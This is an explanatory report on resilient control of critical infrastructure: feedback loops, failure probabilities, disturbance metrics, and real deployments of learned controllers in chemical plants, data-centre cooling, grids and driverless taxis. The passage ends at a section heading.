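# Resilient Control of Critical Infrastructure as a Model for Making AI-Operated Physical Systems Safe

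## What is resilient control, and what changes when the controller is learned?

Resilient control is an approach to designing the automatic control systems that run power grids, chemical plants, waterworks and similar infrastructure. Craig Rieger, David Gertman and Miles McQueen set it out in 2009 at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre. Conventional designs guard mainly against broken parts. Modern control systems also face hackers, unpredictable operators and connections between machines that nobody fully understands, and resilient control treats all of these as ordinary operating conditions. When the approach was developed, engineers wrote nearly every control rule by hand. Software trained on data now does some of that work, and it is an open question whether an approach designed for hand-written controllers also protects processes run by learned ones.

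### The feedback loop

Cruise control is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the speed of the car (the controlled process). A controller, here a small computer, compares the measurement with the speed the driver has chosen (the set point) and calculates how far to open the throttle. An actuator moves the throttle, which changes the engine's power and therefore the car's speed, and the sensor measures the speed again.

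The calculation in the middle is often very short. The most common rule, the PID controller, adds up three terms:

command = Kp × error + Ki × (error accumulated over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the gap between the set point and the measurement, and an engineer chooses the three constants. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, explains what each term does. The proportional term reduces the error but does not eliminate it by itself. On a long hill, the car would settle slightly below the chosen speed, because the extra throttle lasts only while some error remains. The integral term keeps growing until that gap closes. The derivative term anticipates changes, reducing the throttle when the speed is already climbing fast.

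This kind of feedback compensates for headwinds and heavy luggage without measuring either. FBSwiki lists two drawbacks that matter here. A badly tuned loop can become unstable, and sensor errors pass into the process. If the speed sensor reads 10 km/h low, cruise control will hold the car 10 km/h too fast, and a display fed by the same sensor will show the speed the driver set.

Industry arranges many such loops in layers. Engineers call the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual layers. Local controllers run the individual loops. A supervisory system above them collects measurements, displays them to human operators and sends new set points down. On a single site such as a refinery,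 the supervisory layer and its local controllers form a distributed control system. For assets spread over a region, such as pipelines or a power network, a control centre polls remote sites at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds.

Hazardous processes often also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset threshold, this system brings the process to a safe state, for instance by shutting it down. Designers traditionally kept it physically apart from the main control system so that a failure in one would not disable the other, though some modern products let the two communicate. Such a system protects against events that somebody identified in advance. Resilient control is motivated by the concern that the list of those events is incomplete.

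### The 2009 definition

There were two earlier definitions of a resilient control system. In 2006, S. M. Mitchell and M. S. Mannan, writing for chemical engineers, called a control system resilient if its structure and parameters let it tolerate fluctuations. This definition is broad, but it doesn't directly account for people who cause trouble on purpose. A 2008 symposium in Idaho Falls used a narrower definition, "an effective reconstitution of control under attack from intelligent adversaries", which leaves out problems such as a failed valve or a tired operator.

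Rieger, Gertman and McQueen (2009) joined the two concerns in *Resilient Control Systems*. They define a resilient control system as one that maintains "state awareness" and "an accepted level of operational normalcy" through disturbances of every kind, "including threats of an unexpected and malicious nature".

State awareness covers more than the "state" in ordinary control theory, which is a set of physical quantities such as temperatures and flows. Rieger and colleagues wanted operators and automation to know the condition of everything that could disturb normal operation: cyber and physical security, the efficiency and stability of the process, and its compliance with requirements. If a gauge reads 80 degrees, for example, state awareness includes knowing whether to trust the reading. They set out precepts for state awareness, including that it must hold up under unexpected threats,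 and therefore expected ones, and that it should allow lower-level controllers a defined autonomy, because controllers close to the process can respond faster.

The other half of the definition is resilient design, the structure and responses that keep the process acceptable after something goes wrong. Resilience costs money, and an owner deciding how much to buy is also deciding how much risk to accept, given the consequences of failure. The design must support both limiting the damage and restoring the lost function. The word "accepted" in the definition means that a system can perform worse than usual and still count as resilient, provided someone has decided beforehand how much worse is tolerable.

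No system can absorb every disturbance, as a chemical surge tank illustrates. A surge tank is a buffer vessel between two linked processes. Its level rises and falls as the inflow varies, so the outflow to the next process stays steady. The volume of liquid changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow. For example, a tank that holds 10 cubic metres, starts half full, and loses 1 cubic metre a minute more than it receives can shield the next process for five minutes. Then it runs dry and the disturbance passes through. Too much inflow has a similar result once the tank is full.

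As long as the level stays between empty and full, state awareness does little more than confirm that all is well, but it becomes essential when the limit moves. Suppose sludge has filled the bottom 3 cubic metres of the same tank. The level gauge still reads half full, but the margin has shrunk from five minutes to two, and an operator who doesn't know about the sludge will plan for five. Rieger later called this remaining margin adaptive capacity.

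### Attack, people and interdependence

Cyber attack, human action and interdependence make the limit hard to know in practice. Rieger's *Notional Examples and Benchmark Aspects of a Resilient Control System* (2010) combines all three in an invented scenario. A dispatcher at a power company sees a breaker in a remote substation read open, although an instrument further down the line shows power still flowing. A moment later the breaker reads closed again. A crew drives out, finds the lock missing from the fence and the door unlocked, sees no damage and leaves. The door alarm had not sounded because maintenance staff had turned it off and nobody had turned it back on. An intruder had connected a wireless device to the substation's network. A week later several breakers open, the lines to a nearby city overload and the city loses power, while the screens in the control centre show nothing wrong.

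The relays and breakers in this case all operate according to their settings, so an engineer looking for failed parts would find none.

Unlike wear and weather, attackers study their target and choose when to act, so Rieger and colleagues gave up on describing them with probabilities. Conventional control systems help attackers by responding to the same input in the same way each time. The 2009 paper therefore recommends designs that depart from the usual architecture and look random from outside.

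Fatigue, stress and uncertainty make human operators hard to predict, and the alarm in the scenario was off because of an everyday lapse. But people can also make sense of a situation that no designer foresaw, and Rieger and colleagues counted this ability as a source of resilience.

Interdependence is the least intuitive of the three. Idaho National Laboratory's *Resilience Control Systems University Challenge* teaches it with four water tanks. One pump runs constantly, and a valve sets how much of its water enters Tank 4. The rest flows into Tank 1, which drains into Tank 2. A controller that holds the level in Tank 4 perfectly will therefore keep disturbing the level in Tank 2, which another controller regulates, even though each loop is correct on its own. The 2009 paper points out that stabilising every unit in a facility separately does not guarantee that the whole is stable, and networks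 now connect facilities that belong to different companies.

### Reliability, robustness and fault tolerance

Engineers had terms to describe dependable systems long before 2009. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as continuity of correct service, fault tolerance as avoiding service failures when faults are present, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults.

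The surge tank illustrates how reliability, fault tolerance, robustness and resilience differ. A level gauge that works for years without a breakdown is reliable. Three gauges with a majority vote make the measurement fault-tolerant, because one can break without affecting the result. A controller that holds the outflow steady when the inflow swings sharply is robust. But an intruder who alters all three readings at once could still make the tank run dry, even though every gauge works and all three agree. A resilient design would need another way to detect the problem, such as checking the level against the flow meters, and a way to keep the process acceptable in the meantime. NIST similarly warns that redundancy in supervisory systems may not be enough against a malicious attack.

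The boundary between fault tolerance and resilient control is less clear than this example suggests. Avižienis and colleagues already included malicious faults among those a system might tolerate, listed "resilience" as a synonym for fault tolerance, and complained about new names for old ideas. Rieger replied in the 2010 paper that research on dependable computing does not follow a malicious fault through to its effect on a feedback loop, and that fault-tolerant control presupposes a known failure. If a group of sensors in a chemical reactor fails but keeps giving plausible readings, no alarm sounds and nothing prompts the controller to reconfigure itself. Avižienis and colleagues concede part of this when they write that the faults a technique can tolerate depend on what its designers assumed. The difference is real but modest. Fault tolerance works from a list of faults, while Rieger wants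 a system that also survives faults missing from the list. Even such a system cannot respond to a condition that leaves no trace in its data.

Resilient control also shares a word, and some ancestry, with resilience engineering, a branch of safety science that took shape around the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts*, by Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson. In the book's *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel objected that hindsight dominates safety work, because organisations mostly try to prevent the accident they have just had. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* defines a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance to keep performing as required. This sounds close to the 2009 definition, and Rieger and colleagues cite the 2006 book. However, resilience engineering studies how people and organisations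 cope with surprise under time pressure. Resilient control deals with engineered loops that have set points and physical limits, so its researchers can hope to measure things that resilience engineers mostly have to observe and interpret. The shared word is a poor guide in any case, because it has several technical uses. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future*, Woods (2015) called resilience "hyper-popular" and sorted those uses into four concepts.

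### What a learned controller is

A learned controller gets its rule for turning measurements into actions from training on data or simulation. The rule is typically a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training program can run the network on a simulated process, score the result (for steady outflow or low energy use, say), change the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeat this many times. Alternatively, it can adjust the numbers until the network reproduces the recorded actions of human drivers or operators. The trained network then replaces the existing controller in the loop. It may command actuators directly or choose set points for conventional controllers. The sensors, actuators and controlled process can stay the same.

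Learned controllers are a sharp break from industrial practice. Rieger (2014), in *Resilient Control Systems Practical Metrics Basis for Defining Mission Impact*, observed that modern control systems mostly run digital versions of algorithms invented before 1950, and that most feedback loops still use some form of PID. An engineer can read a PID rule and, given a simple model of the process (how strongly it reacts, how quickly, and after what delay), calculate where the loop will become unstable. A neural network also produces a command for every input, but its parameters do not form a rule that a person can read, and no comparably short calculation shows where the loop will become unstable.

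A learned controller's behaviour also depends on the conditions its training covered. The 2010 paper describes an invented facility that handles hazardous substances, where a neural network adjusts the temperature set points to save energy. When a damper fails and blocks the exhaust air, a situation outside the network's training, the network still lowers the set points at the start of the working day. The conventional PID controller contributes to the problem by adding coolant until the coils freeze. Rieger found hand-written supervisory logic brittle for much the same reason, since it too covers only the operating conditions its designers had in mind. If the designers recorded those conditions, a colleague can look them up, but the corresponding assumptions of a learned controller are scattered through its training data.

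Finally, a learned controller can change. Its owner or supplier may retrain it, and some designs keep learning while they operate. A few changed constants in a PID rule are easy to inspect, but retraining can alter a network's response in situations where nobody intended a change. Leaving the controller unchanged is also risky, because equipment ages and the process moves away from the training data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks of putting AI into OT.

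### Three tests of transfer

Whether an approach designed for readable controllers also works for learned ones depends on three tests. A system could pass one and fail another.

The first question is whether the approach's assumptions hold. Resilient control is designed to handle unexpected events caused by attackers, people and complex interconnections, but it has much less to offer when the controller itself behaves unexpectedly. It also relies on someone being able to say what level of performance is acceptable and roughly where the limit lies. In a surge tank, for example, the walls clearly mark that limit.

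Some resilient control methods are more likely than others to still work when the controller is learned. Checking a level gauge against flow meters should be just as useful whatever kind of controller receives the reading. Methods that require engineers to predict the controller's response are less certain to work, as are plans to fall back on a simpler controller if nobody can tell when to switch.

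The last test concerns the evidence for trusting a controller. For a PID loop, that evidence is calculation and long experience with a rule that stays the same until someone retunes it. Years of safe operation with a learned controller are evidence about only one version of it, under the conditions it met. After the owner retrains it, someone has to decide how much of that record still applies.

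## Where does AI already operate grids, plants and vehicles, and what can each fall back on?

As of late 2026, learned controllers run parts of at least two process plants, set the cooling in some data centres and drive thousands of taxis with nobody at the wheel. AI control of power grids is less advanced. Vendors sell grid operators AI that makes predictions, but most published work on AI that operates a grid is still at the research stage.

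### Advice, set points and direct control

The harm a bad output can do depends on whether a person or a conventional controller acts between the AI and the equipment. When AI only advises, a person decides whether to follow the advice. When it adjusts set points, conventional controllers receive its targets but still do the second-by-second regulation and keep their own limits. When it acts directly, it moves the valve, switch or brake itself.

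Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from sensors and actuators at Level 0 to office networks at Levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and their partners published guidance with examples of AI at each level. Sensors at Level 0 mainly supply training data. At Level 1, some newer local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. At Level 2, which supervises a single process, AI models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. At Level 3, which covers the whole site, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions. The agencies place large language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5, and write that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

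These examples mix established uses with potential ones, so they are not a list of what is running. Most are advisory. The agencies are wary of AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control where no human is in the loop, and setting thresholds at which the system reverts to conventional automation. Several working systems already give AI more control than these examples do.

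### A distillation column and a gas plant

A distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating liquids according to their boiling points. Its operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam, and changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. Neither PID control nor the more elaborate software that coordinates several control loops could manage this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

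The owner, then part of the chemical company JSR and now ENEOS Materials, gave the job to a controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation supplier. Yokogawa trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and scoring) on a simulator built from the plant's data. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and, if they accepted them, typed into the control system. After that, the controller moved the valves itself.

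Its first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years. The companies report 40% less steam use than under manual control, counting only the steam used to hold the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption.

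Written rules limit what the AI may command. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) remain active, and operators can switch the AI off and return to the ordinary control system. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff say they have since grown comfortable with it.

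This record may not come from a single controller. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new version took over in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The two statements may concern different shutdowns, but the earlier version ran for the 35 days and its successor for most of the four years. The figures come from the companies themselves or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so ENEOS's decision to keep the system running for years is better evidence that it works than the percentages are.

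Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a larger successor in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers jointly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, which uses a chemical called amine to strip corrosive and poisonous gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Initial results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use. Because the controllers run linked equipment, they could interfere with one another as in Idaho's four-tank exercise, so coordination matters as much as the skill of each controller.

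### Data centre cooling

Google's data centres also moved from advice to control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. It reportedly cut cooling energy by 40%, although *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Operators found the recommendations too much effort to carry out, and in 2018 Google let the AI carry them out itself.

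*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI that controls cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system discards any action in which it has low confidence or which would break a safety constraint. It sends the best of the remaining actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks the command against its own constraints before acting. If the AI breaks a constraint, control switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the site's ordinary rules at any time. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical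 baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later.

Gamble and Gao call this direct control, but the AI's commands still pass through the local system before reaching the machines. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, later tested an algorithm they call similar to Google's on a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The algorithm chose set points, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and switched equipment on and off. Every five minutes it tested about 100,000 combinations on its prediction model, discarded those likely to break a limit, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. To make the comparison fair, the researchers alternated days between the AI and the supplier's conventional controller. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site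 and 13% less at the other.

Software can refuse a set point outside the permitted range, but Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee that the AI would respect limits on later results, such as a temperature reached some time after the command. The AI respects those limits only if its model predicts the results correctly. This makes the separate check in the building's own management system important, because it can alter a command before it reaches the equipment. The AI also retrained every day, so the savings came from a long series of slightly different controllers.

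Later figures vary widely. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites savings of 5.5% at part load and 3% at full load in a tropical facility, while *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites 14–21% in a production data centre. These figures are hard to compare because the sites and baselines differ. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use has not kept pace with the algorithms, and *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployment in its field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the two-building trial as reinforcement learning but calls for a primary source before counting Google's data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, since trained networks predict the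 effects of each action in both cases.

### Power grids

Running a grid involves forecasting, dispatch (deciding how much each power station produces) and topology (deciding which lines and switches are connected). Forecasting is the easiest place to use AI, because a dispatcher can still question the forecast. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that the vendor products operators use increasingly include models that predict grid frequency. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, so an early warning of a drop gives the control room time to respond.

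Researchers have also trained many models to predict power cuts. Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience*, caution that models with accuracies above 90% often answer a simplified question, such as whether there will be an outage at all, or cover only one kind of event. Models that look further ahead or predict hour by hour are typically less than 80% accurate. A utility deciding where to station repair crews before a storm needs these harder forecasts.

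AI that would operate the grid is at an earlier stage. In a local distribution network, opening one switch and closing another can route power around a damaged line. Nazari and colleagues review reinforcement learning for this kind of switching, for forming small self-sufficient networks after a disaster, and for sending out mobile generators and repair crews. Conventional optimisation for these tasks assumes that the operator knows what has broken and can see the whole network. A learned policy might cope better without that knowledge, which would be useful when a storm has destroyed half the sensors. But it can't be trained by causing blackouts in a real city, so it has to learn the worst cases from a model of the grid, and its behaviour in a real disaster depends on how good that model is.

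On present evidence, AI on grids is mostly used to advise operators. There are few public reports of learned controllers dispatching power stations or switching lines on a live transmission grid, though utilities may be trying more than they publish.

### Driverless fleets

A driverless car doesn't fit naturally into the Purdue model, but its software clearly acts directly, steering and braking with no driver to approve the command. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its cars run in 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 metropolitan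 areas according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 4.08 million rides and drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026. Nobody sits at the wheel of these cars, but remote staff helped them during 161,824 stops, about one every 200 miles or 1,800 a day.

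Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, drove about 34 million kilometres in the same quarter and had passed 390 million in total by the end of October, according to *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results (杨, 2026). It is present in 30 cities, but some of those are still at the testing stage, so the driverless service is smaller than that number suggests.

A car has the advantage of being able to stop, but events in 2026 showed the limits of this fallback. In late March, multiple Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped running abnormally, and the company suspended commercial rides across the city. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that in November the company was still testing on Wuhan's roads to prepare for a phased return. Other drivers can steer around a single stopped car, but many cars stopping together can block the road for everyone,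 including ambulances.

A stationary car on a freeway is dangerous, but continuing to drive can be dangerous too. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it on 11 November. Waymo, which said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, suspended commercial freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them. It had already halted them for more than two months earlier in the year.

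In both countries, the companies' fallback was to withdraw the service from places where it had failed, which no individual car could do. This protects the public from the next incident, but it happens days too late to help with the one in progress.

### Safe states and time to act

The options in the moment differ sharply between plants, grids and cars.

| | Safe state | Time to act | What takes over from the AI |
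|---|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Shutdown, at the cost of lost production | Minutes, for the tasks AI has so far; a separate safety system handles faster dangers | Conventional controllers and operators |
| Power grid | None that is safe for its users | About a tenth of a second to detect a fault; minutes to days for dispatch and forecasts | Conventional protection devices and dispatchers |
| Driverless car | Parked clear of traffic | Fractions of a second | Onboard software that can stop the car; remote staff help afterwards |

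The figure of a tenth of a second for grids comes from simulations that Nazari and colleagues cite, in which a conventional protection scheme detected faults using measurements from across the network. A car at 110 km/h travels 3 metres in that time, and about 9 kilometres in the five minutes between two decisions of the cooling AI.

Switching off a grid endangers the people who depend on it. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's power system in 2017, many communities went without electricity for months, and Nazari and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths. Operators can disconnect some customers to save the rest of the network, but this only limits the harm. A fallback controller therefore has to keep the grid running, perhaps less efficiently, for as long as the main controller is unavailable. Data centre cooling is a milder case of the same problem because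 servers overheat without it, so Google falls back on another set of working rules.

A plant has the most fallback options. It can return to conventional control and, if that fails, shut down. At Yokkaichi, returning to conventional control means people again adjust two valves every 15 minutes, which works as long as they remember how. ENEOS chose the column partly because it still needed such frequent attention, and Sakura said the company did not want to replace automatic loops that already worked well. Because the column's good record comes from a slow task that people had done before and could resume, it is weak evidence for putting a learned controller in a loop that no person could take over in time.

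Remote staff cannot react in time to correct a swerve that takes half a second, so a self-driving car must bring itself to a safe stop before they can help, using some of the same sensors and driving software that may have just failed. If a learned controller ran the fastest tasks on a grid, people would also have too little time to step in, and the controller would not have the option of stopping.

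## Why does resilient control give no probabilities for attack, human action and interdependence, and what does it measure instead?

Safety engineers usually express their confidence in a plant's emergency shutdown equipment as a probability, such as at most a 1 in 200 chance that a valve will fail to close when needed. Resilient control offers no comparable number for attacks, human behaviour or hidden connections between systems. Its researchers instead measure how far a disturbance reduces performance and for how long, or how large a loss the process can take before its performance becomes unacceptable.

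### Failure rates in classical safety engineering

The main standard for electronic safety equipment is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998. It covers functions such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. The standard sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range of failure probabilities (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026).

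| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column applies to functions that a process needs less than once a year on average, and the right-hand column to those it needs more often or all the time. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 11,000 years. Some industries consider SIL 4 unrealistic and never specify it, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

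Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises too far about once a year, and the safety function fails to stop it once in 200 times, which puts the function in SIL 2. On average, the pressure will then rise too far without being stopped about once in 200 years. The owner can check this estimate because maintenance staff test the valves at intervals and record the failures. If valves stick more often than the engineers assumed, the owner can replace them or have them tested more often. The method works because valves of the same design tend to stick for similar physical reasons, so past failures help predict future ones.

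Even in this favourable case, Lundteigen points out that the probability leaves out some types of failure and depends on uncertain data and models. A mistake in a software specification, for example, affects every copy from the first day, so a rate of wear cannot describe it. IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes by requiring stricter design and checking at the higher levels. The current edition, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence. Lundteigen attributes this partly to trained systems having no explicit specification, only the one implied by their training data.

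### Where failure rates run out

Past attacks are less useful for predicting the next attack than past valve failures are for predicting the next stuck valve. Rieger and colleagues argued in 2009 that stochastic methods, which treat events as random with known odds, are "unusable" for attacks because attackers vary so much in ability, objectives and motives. Analysts can compare an anomaly with patterns from earlier attacks, but this may not help much in predicting what the next attacker will do.

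Some people do put probabilities on attacks, such as insurers, who have to estimate how often customers with cyber policies will claim. Idaho National Laboratory's distinction between indiscriminate and targeted attacks helps explain why it can be reasonable either to give probabilities or to decline to. Criminals who send the same malware to thousands of companies cause a steady stream of incidents, so last year's count is some guide to next year's. There is no such record for estimating whether a government will try to black out one city during a particular crisis.

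A determined attacker also adapts. Suppose an engineer estimates that 90% of attacks on a plant would come through its remote-access link and 10% through a maintenance laptop, and the owner closes the link. The attackers switch to the laptop, and the estimate is wrong because the owner acted on it. Game theory can represent an opponent who adapts, but the analyst must first specify what the opponent wants, and the original objection was that attackers' aims vary.

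Petit, Vargas and Kavicky (2020), researchers at US national laboratories, come closer to a probabilistic treatment in *Grid Modernization*. They recommend expressing the consequences of a disruption as probability distributions where possible, for example to give the probability that a utility will lose more than $100 million in revenue. The uncertainties they list include how often events occur and a hurricane's track and wind speed. This approach suits storms well. Their definition of resilience also covers deliberate attacks, but they acknowledge that data on rare events may be sparse or nonexistent. "Unusable" is therefore a fair description of the odds that a capable group will attack a given power station next year, though it is too strong a word for mass malware.

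Human action can be partly quantified. Specialists in human reliability estimate how often people make errors in defined tasks, such as reading a gauge or closing valves in the right order, and adjust for workload, training and experience. Rieger and colleagues accepted this approach for some actions, but considered the methods for linking human reliability to the changing state of a system immature. The estimates also require a defined task. In Rieger's substation scenario, the crew that found an unlocked door, saw no damage and drove away may have followed its instructions perfectly. Error rates also leave out unpredictable actions that help, such as an operator improvising a repair.

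When components are interdependent, multiplying their individual failure probabilities doesn't give the probability that they all fail together. Suppose two pumps are each out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are out 0.01% of the time. If nearly all their failures come from a shared power supply, both are out almost 1% of the time. Assuming independence can therefore understate the risk by a factor of nearly 100, and the error can't be detected from each pump's failure rate alone.

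Finding every such connection is rarely practical. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, note that the interactions become harder to understand as engineers analyze more control loops together, so they have to make assumptions to keep the work manageable. Ten loops form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and a hundred form 4,950.

Engineers mainly lack the likelihood of disturbances caused by attackers, people and hidden connections, though they can often calculate the effects. For example, nobody knows how likely an intruder is to open a particular breaker next year, but an engineer with a model of the network can work out which lines would overload if that breaker opened.

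### The disturbance curve

Rieger measured the effects of a disturbance by plotting the system's performance over time, before, during and after the disturbance. The scale runs from 1 (fully operational) to −1 (total loss of operation), and 0 is the resilience threshold, the lowest acceptable performance.

For example, a pumping station might normally deliver 100 litres of water a second to a town that can manage on 50. On Rieger's scale, 100 litres a second is 1, 50 is 0 and no water is −1. At 75 litres a second, the station has an adaptive capacity of 0.5 and can lose another 25 litres a second before the service becomes unacceptable. At 25 litres a second, it has an adaptive insufficiency of −0.5.

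Now suppose an attack steadily cuts the flow from 100 to 25 litres a second over three hours, where it stays for four hours before staff steadily restore it over another three. Agility is the slope of the curve, which here falls by 0.5 an hour on Rieger's scale and later rises at the same rate. A gentle fall gives operators time to react, and a steep rise means a quick recovery. Brittleness is the area between the curve and the threshold while performance is below the threshold. Here the area is 2.5 on Rieger's scale, or 450 cubic metres of water that the town needed but did not get.

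In Rieger's terms, a resilient system has a brittleness of zero, so whether a system counts as resilient depends heavily on where the owner puts the threshold. If the owner had decided that the town could manage on 20 litres a second, the station would have counted as resilient under the same attack. Under the original threshold, a station that delivered only 51 litres a second for a month would also count as resilient. The curve shows where the owner put the threshold, but not whether that choice was sensible.

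### Lost time and corrupted data

The curve describes the whole system, but disturbances enter through individual control loops. To simplify, Rieger sorted them by their effect on a loop, whatever their origin. This reduces physical faults, attacks and human errors to two quantities, lost time and corrupted data. A misconfigured network switch, an attack that floods the network with traffic and an operator distracted by alarms all delay the correct response. A failing gauge, a forged reading and a mistaken command all put wrong data into the loop.

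Both show up as control error. Rieger used two standard ways of adding up this error over time:

ISE = ∫ error² dt

ITAE = ∫ time × |error| dt

The integral of squared error (ISE) gives extra weight to large errors, and the integral of time multiplied by absolute error (ITAE) gives extra weight to errors that persist. For example, an error of 2 degrees that lasts one minute and an error of 1 degree that lasts four minutes both have an ISE of 4, but the ITAE is 1 for the short error and 8 for the long one.

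Rieger tested the idea on a simulated distillation column with three trays, the levels at which vapour and liquid meet, and applied the same calculation to attacks and operator mistakes. In one scenario, an attacker forged a low reading of the feed rate, so the operator raised the feed by 50%. Product quality fell by 9% at the top of the column and 48% at the bottom. In another, an operator misread the situation during start-up and doubled the feed, and quality fell by 23% at the top and 63% at the bottom.

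Rieger set the threshold for each loop at the point where it would become unstable. No simulated disturbance came close to that point, since the controllers could have reacted at least 28 times more strongly before any loop reached it. The product still deteriorated badly. Stability is therefore too lenient a threshold for an owner who sells the product, so Rieger calculated the cost of waste and lost production separately. Rieger gave no figures for a traffic flood that hit all the controllers at once, and wrote only that the changes would be widespread.

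The error integrals can be calculated without knowing the controller's formula, so they would work for a learned controller too. A serious weakness is that they depend on the measurement. In another of Rieger's scenarios, a level gauge slowly drifts. As with the faulty speed sensor in a car's cruise control, the reading stays at the set point while the real value moves away, so an error calculated from that reading would stay near zero.

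In *Measurement and Analysis of Cyber Resilience for Control Systems*, Jacobs and Hossain-McKenzie of Sandia National Laboratories applied a similar measure to attacks on a simulated power grid. The grid had nine generators in three areas, each with a controller that holds the frequency steady and keeps power exchanges with its neighbours on schedule. Demand jumped after 10 seconds, and an attack ran from 20 to 80 seconds. For each of eight attacks, they calculated a resilience cost by adding the extra squared error and the extra control effort, compared with a run without an attack.

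They also scored each attack with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rank software flaws. An analyst rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, and a formula combines the ratings. Shutting down two generators and reversing the sign of the controllers' error signal both scored 0.8064, the highest in the study, but their resilience costs were 7.9 and 456.7 respectively. A controller with a reversed error signal pushes the frequency further from its target with each attempted correction, and the security score does not account for feedback.

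The model left out the protective relays that would disconnect equipment on a real grid, so the 57-fold difference should not be taken literally. But the comparison shows that engineers can rank attacks by their physical effect without estimating how likely each one is, and that this ranking can differ from the one a security team would use.

### The largest loss a grid can survive

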